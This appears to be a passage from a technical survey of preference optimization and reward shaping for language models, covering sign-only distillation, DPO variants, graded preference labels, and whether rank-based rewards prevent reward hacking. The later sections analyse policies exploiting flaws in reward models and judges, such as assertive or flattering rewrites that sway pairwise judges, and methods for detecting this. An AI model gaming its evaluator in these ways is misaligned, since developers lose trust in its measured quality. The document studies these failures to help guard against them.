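where p is the probability that the teacher gives the token and q is the student's own. The sign is positive if the teacher considers the token more likely than the student does.

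These advantages are extremely uneven in size. In *TV-Regulated OPD*, Xiao, Niu and colleagues (2026) examined 492,173 tokens from one batch and found a median absolute advantage of 0.106 and a maximum of 34.58. The largest 1% accounted for 41% of the sum of squares, which determines gradient noise in the GOPO theorem.

Xiao and colleagues separated each token's advantage into its sign, its size relative to those of other tokens in the response, and the average size across the response. They removed these components in turn while training a 1.5-billion-parameter student on mathematics. The table shows accuracy on the 2024 and 2025 AIME, an American mathematics competition, averaged over the course of training.

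| Signal | Average accuracy |
| --- | --- |
| Raw advantages | 35.4% |
| Relative sizes raised to the power 0.8 | 36.3% |
| Relative sizes raised to the power 0.4 | 36.7% |
| Relative sizes shuffled among the tokens of a response | 34.4% |
| Signs, with one average size per response | 34.7% |
| Signs only | 36.3% |

Shuffling the magnitudes lowered accuracy by only about one point, although it attached large magnitudes to the wrong tokens. Removing the average size for each response raised accuracy from 34.67% to 36.29%, but this was only 0.9 points better than raw advantages. The runs with one average size per response also varied a lot, with a standard deviation of 1.5 points.

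Xiao and colleagues treat these figures as a diagnostic and do not claim statistical significance. That caution is appropriate, since raw advantages reached a best score of 35.8% on the 2025 AIME in the first set of runs but 40.4% in another set with the same two models, which they compared over the first 425 steps. The experiments are fairly good evidence that precise token magnitudes aren't essential, but weak evidence that removing them improves accuracy.

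### Why signs change the objective

Keeping only the signs changes what the student learns to minimize. At a given point in a response, let p(a) and q(a) be the teacher's and student's probabilities for each possible next token a. With raw advantages, the average update is

sum over a of q(a) · log(p(a)/q(a)) · ∇log q(a) = −∇KL(q ‖ p)

Differentiating KL(q ‖ p), the sum of q(a) · log(q(a)/p(a)), confirms this. The gradient is the sum of ∇q(a) · (log(q(a)/p(a)) + 1). The 1 drops out because the probabilities always sum to 1, and substituting ∇q = q∇log q gives the result. Researchers call KL(q ‖ p) the reverse KL divergence because it averages over the student's tokens instead of the teacher's.

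The logarithm is an increasing function, so log(p/q) has the same sign as p − q. With signs only, the average update is therefore

sum over a of sign(p(a) − q(a)) · ∇q(a) = −2∇TV(p, q)

where TV is the total variation distance, half the sum of |p(a) − q(a)| over all tokens. Moving q(a) towards p(a) reduces that token's term at the same rate however large the difference is. Both derivations hold the preceding text fixed and ignore the effect of an update on which texts the student writes later.

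The two measures differ sharply on tokens that the teacher considers very unlikely. Suppose the student gives a token a probability of 10% and the teacher gives it one in a million. That token adds 1.15 to the KL divergence and 0.05 to the total variation distance. If the teacher's probability were one in a trillion, the first figure would rise to 2.53 and the second would hardly change. Both measures are zero if the student matches the teacher exactly, but a student too small to do so may learn a different distribution depending on which measure it is trained to minimize.

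### Restoring one shared scale

Signs have a drawback late in training. As the student approaches the teacher, the raw log ratios shrink and so do the updates, but signs stay at +1 or −1 however slight the disagreement, so the noise in the updates doesn't fade. Without GRPO's division by the group's standard deviation, updates from checkers' rewards also shrink as the policy masters a prompt. *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* points out that this standard deviation, which is √(k(G − k))/G when k of G answers are right, sets the size of the gradient.

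Xiao and colleagues restored this decline in their method, TV-OPD, by multiplying every sign in a training step by the same number:

c = (recent TV distance / initial TV distance)^0.5, kept between 0.1 and 1

If the distance falls to a quarter of its initial value, the scale c is 0.5. The distance is estimated by averaging max(0, 1 − p/q) over the student's sampled tokens, where p and q are the teacher's and student's probabilities for each token. Weighted by q, this term sums to the student's total excess probability, which equals the total variation distance. The estimate needs no further queries to the teacher. The scale depends on a moving average from earlier steps, so noise in the current batch cannot affect that batch's scale. Because c is the same for every token, extreme log ratios cannot dominate an update.

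The next table averages accuracy on the two AIME sets within three stages of training.

| Steps | Raw advantages | Signs only | TV-OPD |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0–250 | 34.0% | 35.9% | 35.0% |
| 275–450 | 41.6% | 41.4% | 41.7% |
| 500–625 | 40.9% | 41.7% | 43.1% |

Using only signs helped most early in training, while TV-OPD did best at the end, although some sign-only runs didn't cover the last stage. Accuracy fell from its best checkpoint to its late average by 2.4 points with TV-OPD and 3.5 points with raw advantages. TV-OPD was therefore modestly more stable late in training, but the raw-advantage runs had declined without collapsing.

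It is unclear how much of the improvement came from the scale, c. Xiao and colleagues trained with AdamW, a variant of Adam, which would cancel c if it were constant. A gradual decline in c can still have some effect on the updates, because Adam typically averages squared gradients over many more steps than the gradients themselves. Xiao and colleagues had no record of c or of the actual parameter changes during these runs.

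With an 8-billion-parameter student, the average over six mathematics benchmarks was 67.0% for raw advantages, 67.5% for signs only and 68.5% for TV-OPD. Clipping the raw advantages also gave 67.5%, so bounding extreme values worked as well as discarding all magnitudes. TV-OPD's lead depended on its exponent of 0.5, since 0.25 and 1 both gave 67.5%. These figures come from each run's best checkpoint, so they exclude any later deterioration.

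Distillation also suits sign-only rewards. The threshold is clear, because the sign changes where the teacher and student give a token equal probability. Each token also gets its own sign, so mistakes on some tokens can cancel out within a response. A reward model usually gives one score to the whole response, so if an error flips the sign of the advantage, the update pushes every token in that response the wrong way.

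## Whether preference strength helps preference optimization

A label that shows which of two responses is better is already a sign-only signal. DPO trains the policy directly on such labels, so there are no scores to rank, clip or rescale. Training still has to separate the two responses by some amount, and DPO sets no limit on that gap. Later methods either fix the gap in advance or set it from a measure of preference strength.

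### How DPO turns labels into gaps

Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, start from the earlier formula for the best policy under a KL penalty. Its normalizer Z cancels between two responses to the same prompt, so the policy implies a reward gap of

h = β log(π(y_w | x) / π_ref(y_w | x)) − β log(π(y_l | x) / π_ref(y_l | x))

where y_w is the preferred response and y_l the other one. Using h as the score difference in the Bradley–Terry loss gives DPO's loss, −log σ(h).

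Each training step pushes h up with a weight of σ(−h), which starts at 0.5 and shrinks towards 0 as h grows. The weight depends on how far the policy has already separated the pair, not on how strongly anyone preferred the response. Rafailov and colleagues found that the model could degenerate without the weight.

When everyone prefers the same response in a pair, the Bradley–Terry loss that DPO uses keeps falling as the gap between the two responses' rewards widens, so no finite gap is optimal. *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences* (Gheshlaghi Azar, Rowland and colleagues, 2024) points out that the optimal policy then never gives the rejected response, however large the KL penalty's weight β is.

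Most datasets have one label per pair, so every pair looks unanimous. Even with three labels, a pair on which 80% of people agree looks unanimous 52% of the time. Training ends before any gap becomes infinite, so the size of each gap depends partly on the learning rate and the number of steps.

A reward model trained on the same labels has the same problem in principle. Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues argue that the problem does less harm there because developers regularize reward models, which keeps the scores moderate and allows the KL penalty to hold the fine-tuned model close to the reference model. DPO doesn't train a separate reward model, so it lacks this protection.

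### A fixed gap for every pair

Their alternative, Identity Preference Optimization (IPO), maximizes the average probability that people prefer the policy's response to a comparison response, minus a KL penalty. DPO in effect maximizes the log odds of that preference, which have no upper limit. IPO's reward stays between 0 and 1, as PAR's does. For a single labeled pair, its loss is proportional to

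(h − ½)²

The table shows the gap that minimizes each loss when many people label the same pair.

| Share of people who prefer the response | DPO | IPO |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 50% | 0 | 0 |
| 73% | 1.0 | 0.23 |
| 80% | 1.4 | 0.30 |
| 99% | 4.6 | 0.49 |
| 100% | Infinite | 0.50 |

With IPO, β controls drift again. A gap of ½ multiplies the odds of the preferred response by 148 when β is 0.1 and by only 1.6 when β is 1.

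Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues tested this on toy problems, without a language model. One problem had three possible responses and one label for each pair. DPO learned to always give the winning response at every β they tried, while IPO stayed close to the reference policy when β was large.

A drawback of IPO is that it sets the same target for a corrected typo and a corrected medical error. *Margin Adaptive DPO* (2025) notes that IPO amplifies the training signal for pairs whose true gap is below ½ and dampens it for pairs with a larger gap. A rank-based reward has a similar effect within a group because its steps are equal.

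A fixed gap can also be too small to change which response the policy favors. *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings* (2024) shows that IPO adds its target gap to the preference the reference policy already has. If the reference policy makes the rejected response 1,000 times as likely as the preferred one and β is 0.1, a perfect fit to IPO's target still leaves the rejected response about seven times as likely. Whether that is a failure depends on how much the developer trusts a single label compared with the reference policy.

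### Adding an offset

Amini, Vieira and Cotterell (2024), in *Direct Preference Optimization with an Offset*, keep DPO's loss but ask for a larger lead when the preference is stronger. Their method, ODPO, uses

−log σ(h − Δ)

where the offset Δ increases with the difference between the two responses' scores. In the main experiments, Δ is the logarithm of that difference. The scores come from a sentiment classifier, a toxicity classifier or people's ratings on a seven-point scale.

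An offset changes how hard training pushes on each pair, but it doesn't cap the gap h, because the loss still falls as h grows. The weight on a pair becomes σ(Δ − h). If d is the difference in scores, the weight at the start of training is d/(1 + d), while DPO gives every pair 0.5. In the sentiment experiment, where scores ranged from 0 to 2, a pair that differed by 0.1 started with a weight of 0.09 and a pair that differed by 2 started with 0.67, so the main change from DPO is that near-ties count for much less.

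Amini and colleagues trained GPT-2 Large to write positive film reviews, using many values of β, and looked for the runs with the best trade-offs between reward and KL divergence. All of the best runs used ODPO with 5,000 or 10,000 pairs, and 66% did with 7,500 pairs.

Amini and colleagues also trained a 2.7-billion-parameter model to write less toxic text. With 8,000 or 9,000 pairs, ODPO cut toxicity almost by half, while DPO hardly reduced it. With 10,000 pairs, DPO nearly caught up, and only 57% of the best runs used ODPO. They conclude that offsets help most when data are scarce. That is plausible, but 10,000 pairs is only 11% more than 9,000, so such an abrupt change may be partly due to chance. In both tasks, the classifier that set the offsets also graded the results, which favors ODPO.

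The summarization experiment used human ratings for the offsets and GPT-4 as the judge. ODPO's win rates against DPO were 51%, 50%, 62%, 48% and 57% at five sampling temperatures, an average of 54%. Each of these five win rates is based on 100 prompts and has a standard error of about five points, so only the 62% is clearly above 50%.

The scaling of the offset also mattered. In the film review task, ODPO reached a reward of about 0.8 at a KL divergence of 0.4 when the offset used the logarithm of the difference, but needed a divergence of about 1 to reach the same reward with the raw difference. This fits the argument for keeping magnitudes but compressing them.

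### Matching a reward model's gaps

The other way to use strength is to make it the target. Gao, Chang and colleagues (2024), in *REBEL*, sample two responses, score them with a reward model and train the policy to reproduce the difference d between their scores:

(h − d)²

In REBEL, h measures change from the policy at the start of the current training round, and 1/η replaces β. If the fit is perfect, each round multiplies the odds of the better response by exp(ηd). Ten rounds multiply them by exp(10ηd), so drift from the original model accumulates, as it does with the moving reference points described earlier. Reward model distillation (Fisch et al., 2024) uses the same squared loss but measures h from a fixed reference policy. Cardinal DPO does the same, but replaces d with a labeler's stated price.

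*Reward-aware Preference Optimization* (Sun, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) brings DPO, IPO and several other methods into one framework, RPO. Its loss is a distance between h and a multiple of the reward model's gap. The framework lets researchers vary the objective, the number of responses per prompt and the type of reward model one at a time, whereas most comparisons between published methods change several of these at once.

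| Method | Loss for one pair | Gap with the lowest loss | Source of strength |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| DPO | −log σ(h) | Infinite | None |
| IPO | (h − ½)² | ½ | None |
| ODPO | −log σ(h − Δ) | Infinite | Classifier scores or human ratings |
| REBEL and reward model distillation | (h − d)² | d | Reward model |
| RPO | Distance between h and a multiple of d | That multiple of d | Reward model |

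The effect of preference strength is hard to isolate in REBEL's results. REBEL beat DPO on summarization with a 6.9-billion-parameter model, and an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model trained with REBEL reached a length-controlled win rate of 30.1% on AlpacaEval 2.0. But REBEL collects new responses from the policy as it improves, while standard DPO learns from a fixed dataset, so the new responses could account for the gain over DPO. In the earlier comparison by Matrenok and colleagues, which used the same datasets for both methods, REBEL had no clear advantage over DPO.

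One reason may be where the gaps come from. A reward model fitted to plain comparisons adds no new information about strength, although pooling similar pairs makes one odd label count for less. It can also score the worse response much higher than the better one. *Beyond Binary Preferences* tested a reward model trained with the plain Bradley–Terry loss on RewardBench, a set of response pairs with known winners. When this model picked the wrong response, it scored that response 3.8 points higher on average, and up to 20 points higher in the worst cases. Under a squared loss with β = 1, a 20-point error trains the policy to multiply the odds of the worse response by about 485 million. DPO trained on the same model's rankings would also push the policy the wrong way on that pair, but no harder than on any other pair with the same h.

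### What "slightly better" means

Developers can ask people how strongly they prefer a response instead of inferring it. Labelers often choose from grades such as "significantly better" and "slightly better", and developers have converted these grades to numbers in at least three ways. One is the margin that Meta used for Llama 2. A second, used with the public preference dataset HelpSteer2, multiplies the loss on each pair by its grade. A third treats the grade as a soft label, the probability that a person would prefer the chosen response. The table gives the values for each approach from *Beyond Binary Preferences*, and the last column gives the Bradley–Terry gap that matches each probability.

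| Grade | Margin | Weight on the loss | Soft label | Gap for the soft label |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Significantly better | 3 | 3 | 95% | 2.9 |
| Better | 2 | 2 | 85% | 1.7 |
| Slightly better | 1 | 1 | 75% | 1.1 |
| Negligibly better | 0 | Not used | 65% | 0.6 |

Preference strength can enter the loss as a margin, a weight or a soft label, and each has a different effect. A margin sets a minimum gap between the scores of the preferred and rejected responses, so the loss still falls as the gap grows beyond it. A weight makes a pair count for more when it conflicts with other pairs, which comes closest to Whitfill and Slocum's idea of importance. A soft label is the only one of the three that gives the gap a finite target.

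Liu, Pan and colleagues (2024), in *Reward Modeling with Ordinal Feedback*, give soft labels a theoretical basis. They assume that labelers are right on average, in the way that a crowd's guesses at the weight of an ox can average out close to the truth. If 80% of people would prefer response A, the labels for that pair should average 0.8, whatever grades are on offer. To encourage this, they suggest telling labelers that "slightly better" means 75% of people would agree. The loss is

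−z log σ(d) − (1 − z) log σ(−d)

where z is the label and d is the reward model's score gap. Replacing d with h gives a version for DPO.

Under this assumption, finer grades make the labels less noisy without changing the expected loss. For the pair on which 80% of people prefer A, a label with two options is 1 with probability 0.8 and 0 otherwise, so its variance is 0.16. Suppose labelers can also declare a tie, worth 0.5. If they do so 40% of the time and choose A otherwise, the average is still 0.8, but the variance falls to 0.06. One label with a tie option is then as precise as about 2.7 plain labels on the same pair. By the same calculation, the factor is at least two for any level of agreement.

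Liu and colleagues tested this with simulated labelers. They treated a strong reward model's predicted probabilities as the truth, drew labels from them at different levels of detail, and trained smaller reward models on those labels. The table shows average accuracy on RewardBench over five runs.

| Labels | Llama 3.2, 1B | Gemma 2, 2B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Two options | 76.7% | 82.4% |
| Three options | 80.2% | 85.8% |
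| Five options | 81.0% | 85.8% |
| Exact probability | 81.9% | 87.0% |

Most of the gain comes from adding the tie. The differences were much smaller on new pairs from the training dataset, where the first and last rows were within half a percentage point of each other. The simulation also assumes that labels are right on average, so it shows what ideal labelers would contribute. Real labelers might use "slightly better" for a small difference that everyone can see, and a label of 75% would then be wrong.

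A second experiment held the number of labeled pairs at 32,768 and varied the share that were ties. Accuracy on RewardBench showed no clear trend between 0% and 75% ties. Ties are therefore worth keeping if people have already labeled them, but the result gives developers little reason to seek them out.

### Learning the grades from data

*Beyond Binary Preferences* doesn't assign numbers to the grades in advance. It assumes that each grade covers a range of score gaps and learns the boundaries together with the reward model. If ζ₁ and ζ₂ are the boundaries around "slightly better" and d is the score gap, then

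P(slightly better) = σ(ζ₂ − d) − σ(ζ₁ − d)

Gaps can still grow without limit here, because once every pair falls in the right range, scaling up the scores and the boundaries together lowers the loss. A penalty on large boundaries prevents this.

The paper tested the method on two sets of human labels with seven grades, from −3 to 3, and three base models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. Averaged over these six combinations, accuracy on RewardBench was 78.5% with learned boundaries, 76.8% with weights, 75.4% with margins and 73.8% with soft labels. But learned boundaries did best in only three of the six, and each result comes from a single run.

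The paper's noise test suggests that such differences could be due to chance. The researchers moved varying shares of the labels up or down one grade at random. Accuracy was 84.3% with no labels moved, 80.8% with three-quarters of them moved and 84.6% with all of them moved. The paper attributes this robustness to the learned boundaries. It also suggests that the exact grade matters little, since moving a label by one grade can create or break a tie but never reverses which response wins. Replacing half the labels with random grades, which does reverse some winners, cut accuracy to 75.7%.

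The most direct test of whether strength helps is a comparison with the plain Bradley–Terry loss, which ignores the grades. On one dataset and one base model, learned boundaries reduced the number of RewardBench errors from 433 to 282. The average size of an error fell from 3.8 to 0.5, which the paper presents as a large improvement in calibration. But each model scores on its own scale, and the penalty on boundaries also limits the size of the scores. Dividing the errors by each model's typical score gap would give a fairer comparison. The drop in the number of errors doesn't depend on scale, so it is better evidence that the grades helped.

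Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences*, use quality labels for individual responses instead of grades for pairs. Their reward model predicts a probability for each rating, and they report 2.9% to 7.4% higher accuracy than earlier reward models. Both the model type and the labels changed, so the gain can't be credited to the labels alone.

### When more comparisons do as well

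Meta's experience suggests that plain comparisons can make up for missing margins. Meta dropped Llama 2's margin from Llama 3 because its benefit diminished at larger scale, but still used preference strength to filter out near-ties. According to Liu and colleagues, Llama 3's labelers chose among four grades, and Meta treated "significantly better" and "better" as the same and discarded pairs given the other two grades. ODPO's logarithmic offset reduces the influence of near-ties more gradually, whereas a rank rule gives them a full step.

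If a preference-strength grade only estimates how many people would prefer a response, a developer can get the same information by asking more people or by training a reward model on many similar pairs. Grading is then worthwhile if it costs less than collecting the extra labels. It probably does when each pair takes a long time to read, because choosing a grade adds little to that time. A developer who already has plenty of labels may gain more from covering new prompts than from grading old ones.

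If preference strength means importance, no number of comparisons can measure it, as Whitfill and Slocum's proof about the two developers shows. Soft labels don't solve this problem. A labeler who grades by how many people would agree will give the top grade to both a corrected typo and a corrected medical error. To tell them apart, the developer has to ask how much each correction matters.

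## Whether rank-only rewards prevent reward hacking

Ranking caps the influence of any single response the evaluator overrates, so it should help against reward hacking when the damage comes from very large scores. It should help much less when an exploit only has to rank above the policy's legitimate responses.

### One false score in a group of eight

Suppose a reward model scores seven honest responses between 1.0 and 1.6 and gives 60 to an eighth that exploits a flaw. Under GRPO, the exploit's advantage is 2.65, the square root of 7 and the highest possible in a group of eight. The honest responses all get between −0.39 and −0.36, so the policy learns almost nothing about which of them is better. If equally spaced ranks replace the scores and the advantages are scaled to the same variance, the exploit gets 1.53 and the honest responses get between −1.53 and 1.09. The three best honest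 responses then get more than half of the total upward push. The push toward the exploit is 42% weaker than with the raw scores, but it is still the strongest in the group.

In a simple model, each update changes the log odds of the exploit in proportion to how far its average advantage exceeds that of honest responses. Under ranks, this difference is 1.53 however common the exploit is. Under GRPO, it starts at 2.65 and falls to about 1.9 when half of the responses use the exploit. The exploit therefore needs about 1.6 times as many updates under ranks as under GRPO to grow from one response in 1,000 to one in two. Under GOPO, which uses larger advantages that range from −2 to 2, it needs 1.2 times as many as under GRPO. Ranking gives the developer more time to notice the exploit but doesn't stop it from spreading.

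The difference is much larger when ranks are compared with centring, which would give the exploit an advantage of about 51. GRPO already removes most of the danger from a single very large score, so ranks add less protection.

### Scores with heavy-tailed errors

Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, make the best theoretical case for bounding rewards. They treat each score as true quality plus an error, which is heavy-tailed if the chance of an extreme value falls more slowly than any exponential curve. If errors are heavy-tailed and true quality is not, a KL penalty gives no protection, because a policy can reach any average score at any KL divergence above zero while its true quality stays at about the reference policy's level.

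A policy can raise its average score by making the most overrated responses slightly less rare. Suppose the chance of a score above t is 1/t², so one response in a million scores above 1,000. A policy that produces such responses one time in 100 raises its average score by about 10 points or more, at a KL divergence of only 0.08 nats. If it instead produces scores above a million one time in 100,000, it gains as much at a KL divergence of only 0.00015 nats. With a light tail, where the chance of a score above t is exp(−t), each of these changes requires a KL divergence of about 10 nats.

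A bounded reward prevents this. If no response can earn more than 1, responses that appear one time in 100 add at most 0.01 to the average, so the policy has to change many of its responses to gain much. Ranks, quantiles and PAR's sigmoid all set such a limit. The limit has to apply to each response. Kwa and colleagues show that bounding only the average score doesn't work, because once the average is high, the policy gains more by reducing its KL divergence than by raising the score further, and it can do both with rare exploits.

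Reward hacking is still possible when the reward is bounded. Suppose a developer keeps only responses that score above some threshold, then raises the threshold. Kwa and colleagues prove that if the scores' errors are independent of quality and have a sufficiently heavier tail, the average quality of the remaining responses falls back to the reference policy's average. At a high enough threshold, nearly all of the remaining responses passed because of error. This selection depends only on the order of the scores, since applying any increasing function to both the scores and the threshold would keep the same responses. A quantile reward with a very small β has much the same effect, because it concentrates the policy on the top-ranked responses.

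The reward models that Kwa and colleagues tested didn't seem to have heavy tails. On text written by a Llama model, the scores of a 7-billion-parameter reward model were roughly normal. A search for inputs with extreme scores found one that scored only 1.9 points above the average. Using it 1% of the time would add 13 nats of KL divergence and raise the average score by about 0.02. Light-tailed scores suggest light-tailed errors but don't prove them, and future reward models could differ. Still, these models don't appear to pose the danger the theory describes, and their reward hacking probably has another cause.

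### Overoptimization in best-of-n sampling

Best-of-n sampling picks the highest-scoring of n responses, so only the order of the scores matters. If magnitudes caused reward hacking, best-of-n should avoid it.

Rank-only rewards do not prevent reward hacking, as Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) found in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. They used a 6-billion-parameter reward model, the gold model, in place of human judgment. It labeled 100,000 pairs of responses, always marking the one it scored higher as preferred, so the labels contained no information about the size of the difference in score. Gao and colleagues trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on 90,000 of these labels. They then selected responses, or trained a language model to produce responses, that a smaller reward model scored highly, and scored the results with the gold model.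 As they optimized harder, the gold score rose and then fell.

With d as the square root of the KL divergence from the original policy, these curves fit the gold score:

Best-of-n: d(α − βd)

Reinforcement learning: d(α − β log d)

Here α and β are constants that depend on the reward model, and β is not the weight of the KL penalty. The best-of-n curve peaks at d = α/(2β) and returns to its starting level at twice that d, where the KL divergence is four times its value at the peak. The reinforcement learning curve returns to its starting level at about 7.4 times the KL divergence of its own peak. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using data up to n = 1,000, and it correctly predicted results up to n = 60,000.

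A toy example shows how order alone can produce such a curve. Suppose true quality follows a standard normal distribution, and the reward model scores responses perfectly except for one in 1,000, which triggers a flaw in the model and gets a huge score unrelated to its quality.

| n | KL divergence | Chance that no response triggers the flaw | Average quality of the chosen response |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
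| 1 | 0 | 99.9% | 0 |
| 10 | 1.4 nats | 99% | 1.5 |
| 100 | 3.6 nats | 90% | 2.3 |
| 1,000 | 5.9 nats | 37% | 1.2 |
| 10,000 | 8.2 nats | 0.005% | 0.0 |

Replacing the huge scores with ranks would change nothing in the table.

BOND's reward is the logarithm of a response's quantile. With this reward and a KL penalty of weight 1/(n − 1), the ideal policy reproduces best-of-n exactly, so training on a rank-only reward can lead to the same overoptimization as best-of-n sampling.

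Gao and colleagues also trained policies with PPO, which uses the sizes of the scores as well as their order. PPO needed far more KL divergence than best-of-n to reach the same gold score. But at equal scores from the smaller reward model, the two methods' curves looked similar, and PPO peaked at a higher gold score. This comparison gives no sign that using only the order is safer, though the methods differ in too many ways for it to show that using the sizes helps.

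### How much optimization comparisons can support

The most recent update of this work suggests that the amount of comparison data sets a limit that no treatment of the scores can remove. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, assume that the true rewards of possible responses are independent and normally distributed with standard deviation σ. A developer has M pairwise comparisons and a KL budget of K. They prove that

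gain in true reward ≤ σ · √(2 · min(K, log(1 + 2pM)))

where p is the share of all responses that are relevant to a given prompt. The part with K is the familiar cost of moving away from the reference policy. The part with M holds because the comparisons cover at most 2M responses, and a policy can't expect to do better than choosing the best relevant response among them. The proof lets the policy use the comparisons in any way, so it covers reward models, ranks and direct training alike.

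The experiments used a gold model with 70 billion parameters and reward models with 0.6 to 4 billion. The reward models were trained on between 600 and 300,000 comparisons (M) and used to select the best of up to 8,192 responses. The highest gold reward each reward model achieved grew in line with √(log M), which rises by only 40% when M rises 500-fold. For the smallest reward model, log M fitted almost as well, but growth in proportion to M or √M fitted much worse. The pattern was similar when simulated noise made a third of the labels wrong.

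The result was also similar when Aouad and colleagues replaced best-of-n with exponential weighting, which uses the sizes of the scores. They recommend letting K grow with log(pM). A larger budget risks overoptimization, and switching to ranks would not remove that risk.

### Hacking without a separate reward model

Training directly on comparisons doesn't prevent the problem either. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues, 2024), the researchers trained models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters to summarize online posts. They used DPO, IPO and SLiC, a related method whose loss stops falling once the preferred response leads by a fixed margin. For each method, they tried seven strengths of KL constraint and had GPT-4 judge the summaries.

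With all three methods, quality rose and then fell as KL divergence increased. In many runs with a weak constraint, the policy was best after only a quarter of the training data. A length penalty improved the balance between length and quality in some runs but didn't stop the decline, so longer summaries weren't the only problem.

IPO was the least prone to overoptimization, and with the largest model it showed little or none. All the methods used sign-only labels, so IPO's finite target seems to have helped by limiting how far those labels can move the policy. DPO does not limit the gap between preferred and rejected responses, so it is an imperfect test of rank rewards, whose advantages are bounded.

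### Pressure that does not fade

Some response always ranks first, even when all eight are equally good. If the order among equally good responses is random, the resulting updates mostly cancel out over many groups, but they add up if a flaw in the evaluator decides the order.

Suppose a score is the sum of true quality and a small bonus for sounding confident, and the two vary independently among the policy's responses. Early in training, the standard deviation is 1 for quality and 0.2 for the bonus, so the score's correlation is 0.98 with quality and 0.20 with the bonus. Later, the policy has learned to answer well every time, and the standard deviation of quality has fallen to 0.1 while that of the bonus is still 0.2. The score's correlation is now 0.45 with quality and 0.89 with the bonus.

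GRPO shares a weakness with rank rules. Both keep the updates at full strength throughout, so the pull toward sounding confident becomes more than four times as strong. With centring, that pull would stay the same, while the pull toward quality would shrink as there was less left to gain.

A fixed reference policy avoids this by letting the reward level off. Fu and colleagues suggest stopping training when PAR's reward plateaus. Ranks within a group don't show when to stop, so a developer has to monitor something else. Raw scores are one option, but they keep rising during hacking.

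In *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF*, Miao, Ding and colleagues (2025) train a reward model to keep only information that helps predict preferences. To detect hacking, they measure how far the reward model's internal representation of each response lies from its representations of responses written before reinforcement learning. Hacked responses were outliers across four language models and 15 datasets, so a developer can use the share of outliers to decide when to stop training. The method works whether training uses scores or ranks.

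### Turning scores into win rates

The closest thing to a direct test of ranking comes from image generation. In *Pref-GRPO*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2025) used GRPO to train FLUX.1-dev, a text-to-image model. With HPSv2 as the reward model, the images became oversaturated and their quality collapsed around step 160, although the reward kept rising. With UnifiedReward, the images drifted toward an unnaturally dark style.

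The researchers attribute reward hacking to the way GRPO magnifies small reward differences between similar images, a problem they call illusory advantage. To fix it, they use a separate model to compare every pair of images in a group, then reward each image with the share of its comparisons that it wins.

They also ran a version that kept UnifiedReward but converted its scores into win rates, to separate the effect of the new reward from that of the new evaluator. Without ties, these win rates are equally spaced ranks. The table gives results on two benchmarks of how well images match their prompts, and UnifiedReward's average score.

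| Training | UniGenBench | GenEval | UnifiedReward score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 61.3 | 62.9 | 3.04 |
| UnifiedReward scores | 63.6 | 67.3 | 3.14 |
| Win rates from UnifiedReward scores | 64.3 | 68.1 | 3.20 |
| Win rates from direct comparisons | 69.5 | 70.5 | 3.26 |

Wang and colleagues report that converting the scores to ranks greatly reduced the dark drift, and their sample images support this. Their result is the best evidence that ranking can reduce hacking when the evaluator stays the same. On UniGenBench, however, the full method beats raw scores by 5.8 points, of which only 0.7 come from ranking and the rest from the new evaluator. The policy trained on ranks also got a higher UnifiedReward score than the one trained to maximize that score. If ranking had mainly stopped the policy from exploiting UnifiedReward, that score would probably have been lower, so part of the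 gain may come from more effective training.

Illusory advantage can't explain why ranking helped. GRPO standardizes the win rates too, so a group of near-ties still gets a full-sized update. Ranking changes the advantages only when the scores are unevenly spaced. For example, when one unusually dark image scores well above seven others with similar scores, ranking reduces that image's advantage by up to 42%.

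Wang and colleagues also reversed 10% of the comparisons at random during training, which lowered the UniGenBench score only from 69.5 to 67.9. This test shows robustness to random errors but doesn't measure resistance to reward hacking, because a policy can't learn to exploit errors that have no pattern.

### Judges distracted by style

Replacing scores with direct comparisons can make an evaluator easier to fool. In *Pairwise or Pointwise?*, Tripathi, Wadhwa and colleagues (2025) recorded which of two answers a language model judge preferred on tasks from MT-Bench, a set of conversation tasks. They then had another model rewrite the losing answer to sound more assertive, wordier or more flattering, without changing its facts. The judge switched to the rewritten answer in about 35% of cases when it compared the two directly, and in about 9% when it scored each one separately. The gap was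 similar for all four judges, which had between 3 and 72 billion parameters.

A judge that gives most answers the same score will rarely switch, even when it should, so a low switching rate could mean that separate scoring is insensitive. Tripathi and colleagues address this with a second experiment, where a program could check whether answers followed formatting instructions. Judges usually recognized the better answer with either method. When the worse answer was made to sound assertive, direct comparison became much less accurate, especially if that answer broke only one or two of the three instructions, while separate scoring stayed about as accurate.

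When two answers followed all the instructions equally well, scoring them separately produced a tie in 85–93% of cases, while comparing them directly produced a tie in only 2–7%. A judge that has to find a difference between equally good answers is likely to find one in style. In training, the answer with the preferred style would then count as a win, and the policy would learn that style.

This complicates the earlier evidence that language models compare responses better than they grade them. Comparison reveals small differences in quality, but also in other features that make the judge prefer a response. Ranking separately scored responses doesn't easily solve this, because much of the protection from separate scoring comes from ties and near-ties, and a rank rule gives near-tied responses rewards that differ by a full rank.

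Tripathi and colleagues also tested whether models could climb a leaderboard this way, by making the answers of the three lowest-ranked models more assertive. These models rose sharply when the ranking came from direct comparisons, and less when it came from separate scores converted into wins and losses. The researchers did not train a policy in these experiments, but a policy rewarded for winning comparisons would have an incentive to make its answers more assertive.

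### Preferences that go in circles

Direct comparisons can also form cycles, in which A beats B, B beats C and C beats A. *Voting with the Graph* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) had judges compare four responses to each prompt and found cycles for 5.0% of prompts with GPT-5.2 as the judge and 8.2% with DeepSeek-V3.2. Cycles are more common when responses are close in quality. *Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge* (Xu, Ruis and colleagues, 2025) compared responses from three models and, with GPT-4-Turbo as the judge, found inconsistent triples in 4% of cases when the models clearly differed and 8% when they were similar. With the weaker GPT-3.5-Turbo as the judge, the rate exceeded 20% in both cases.

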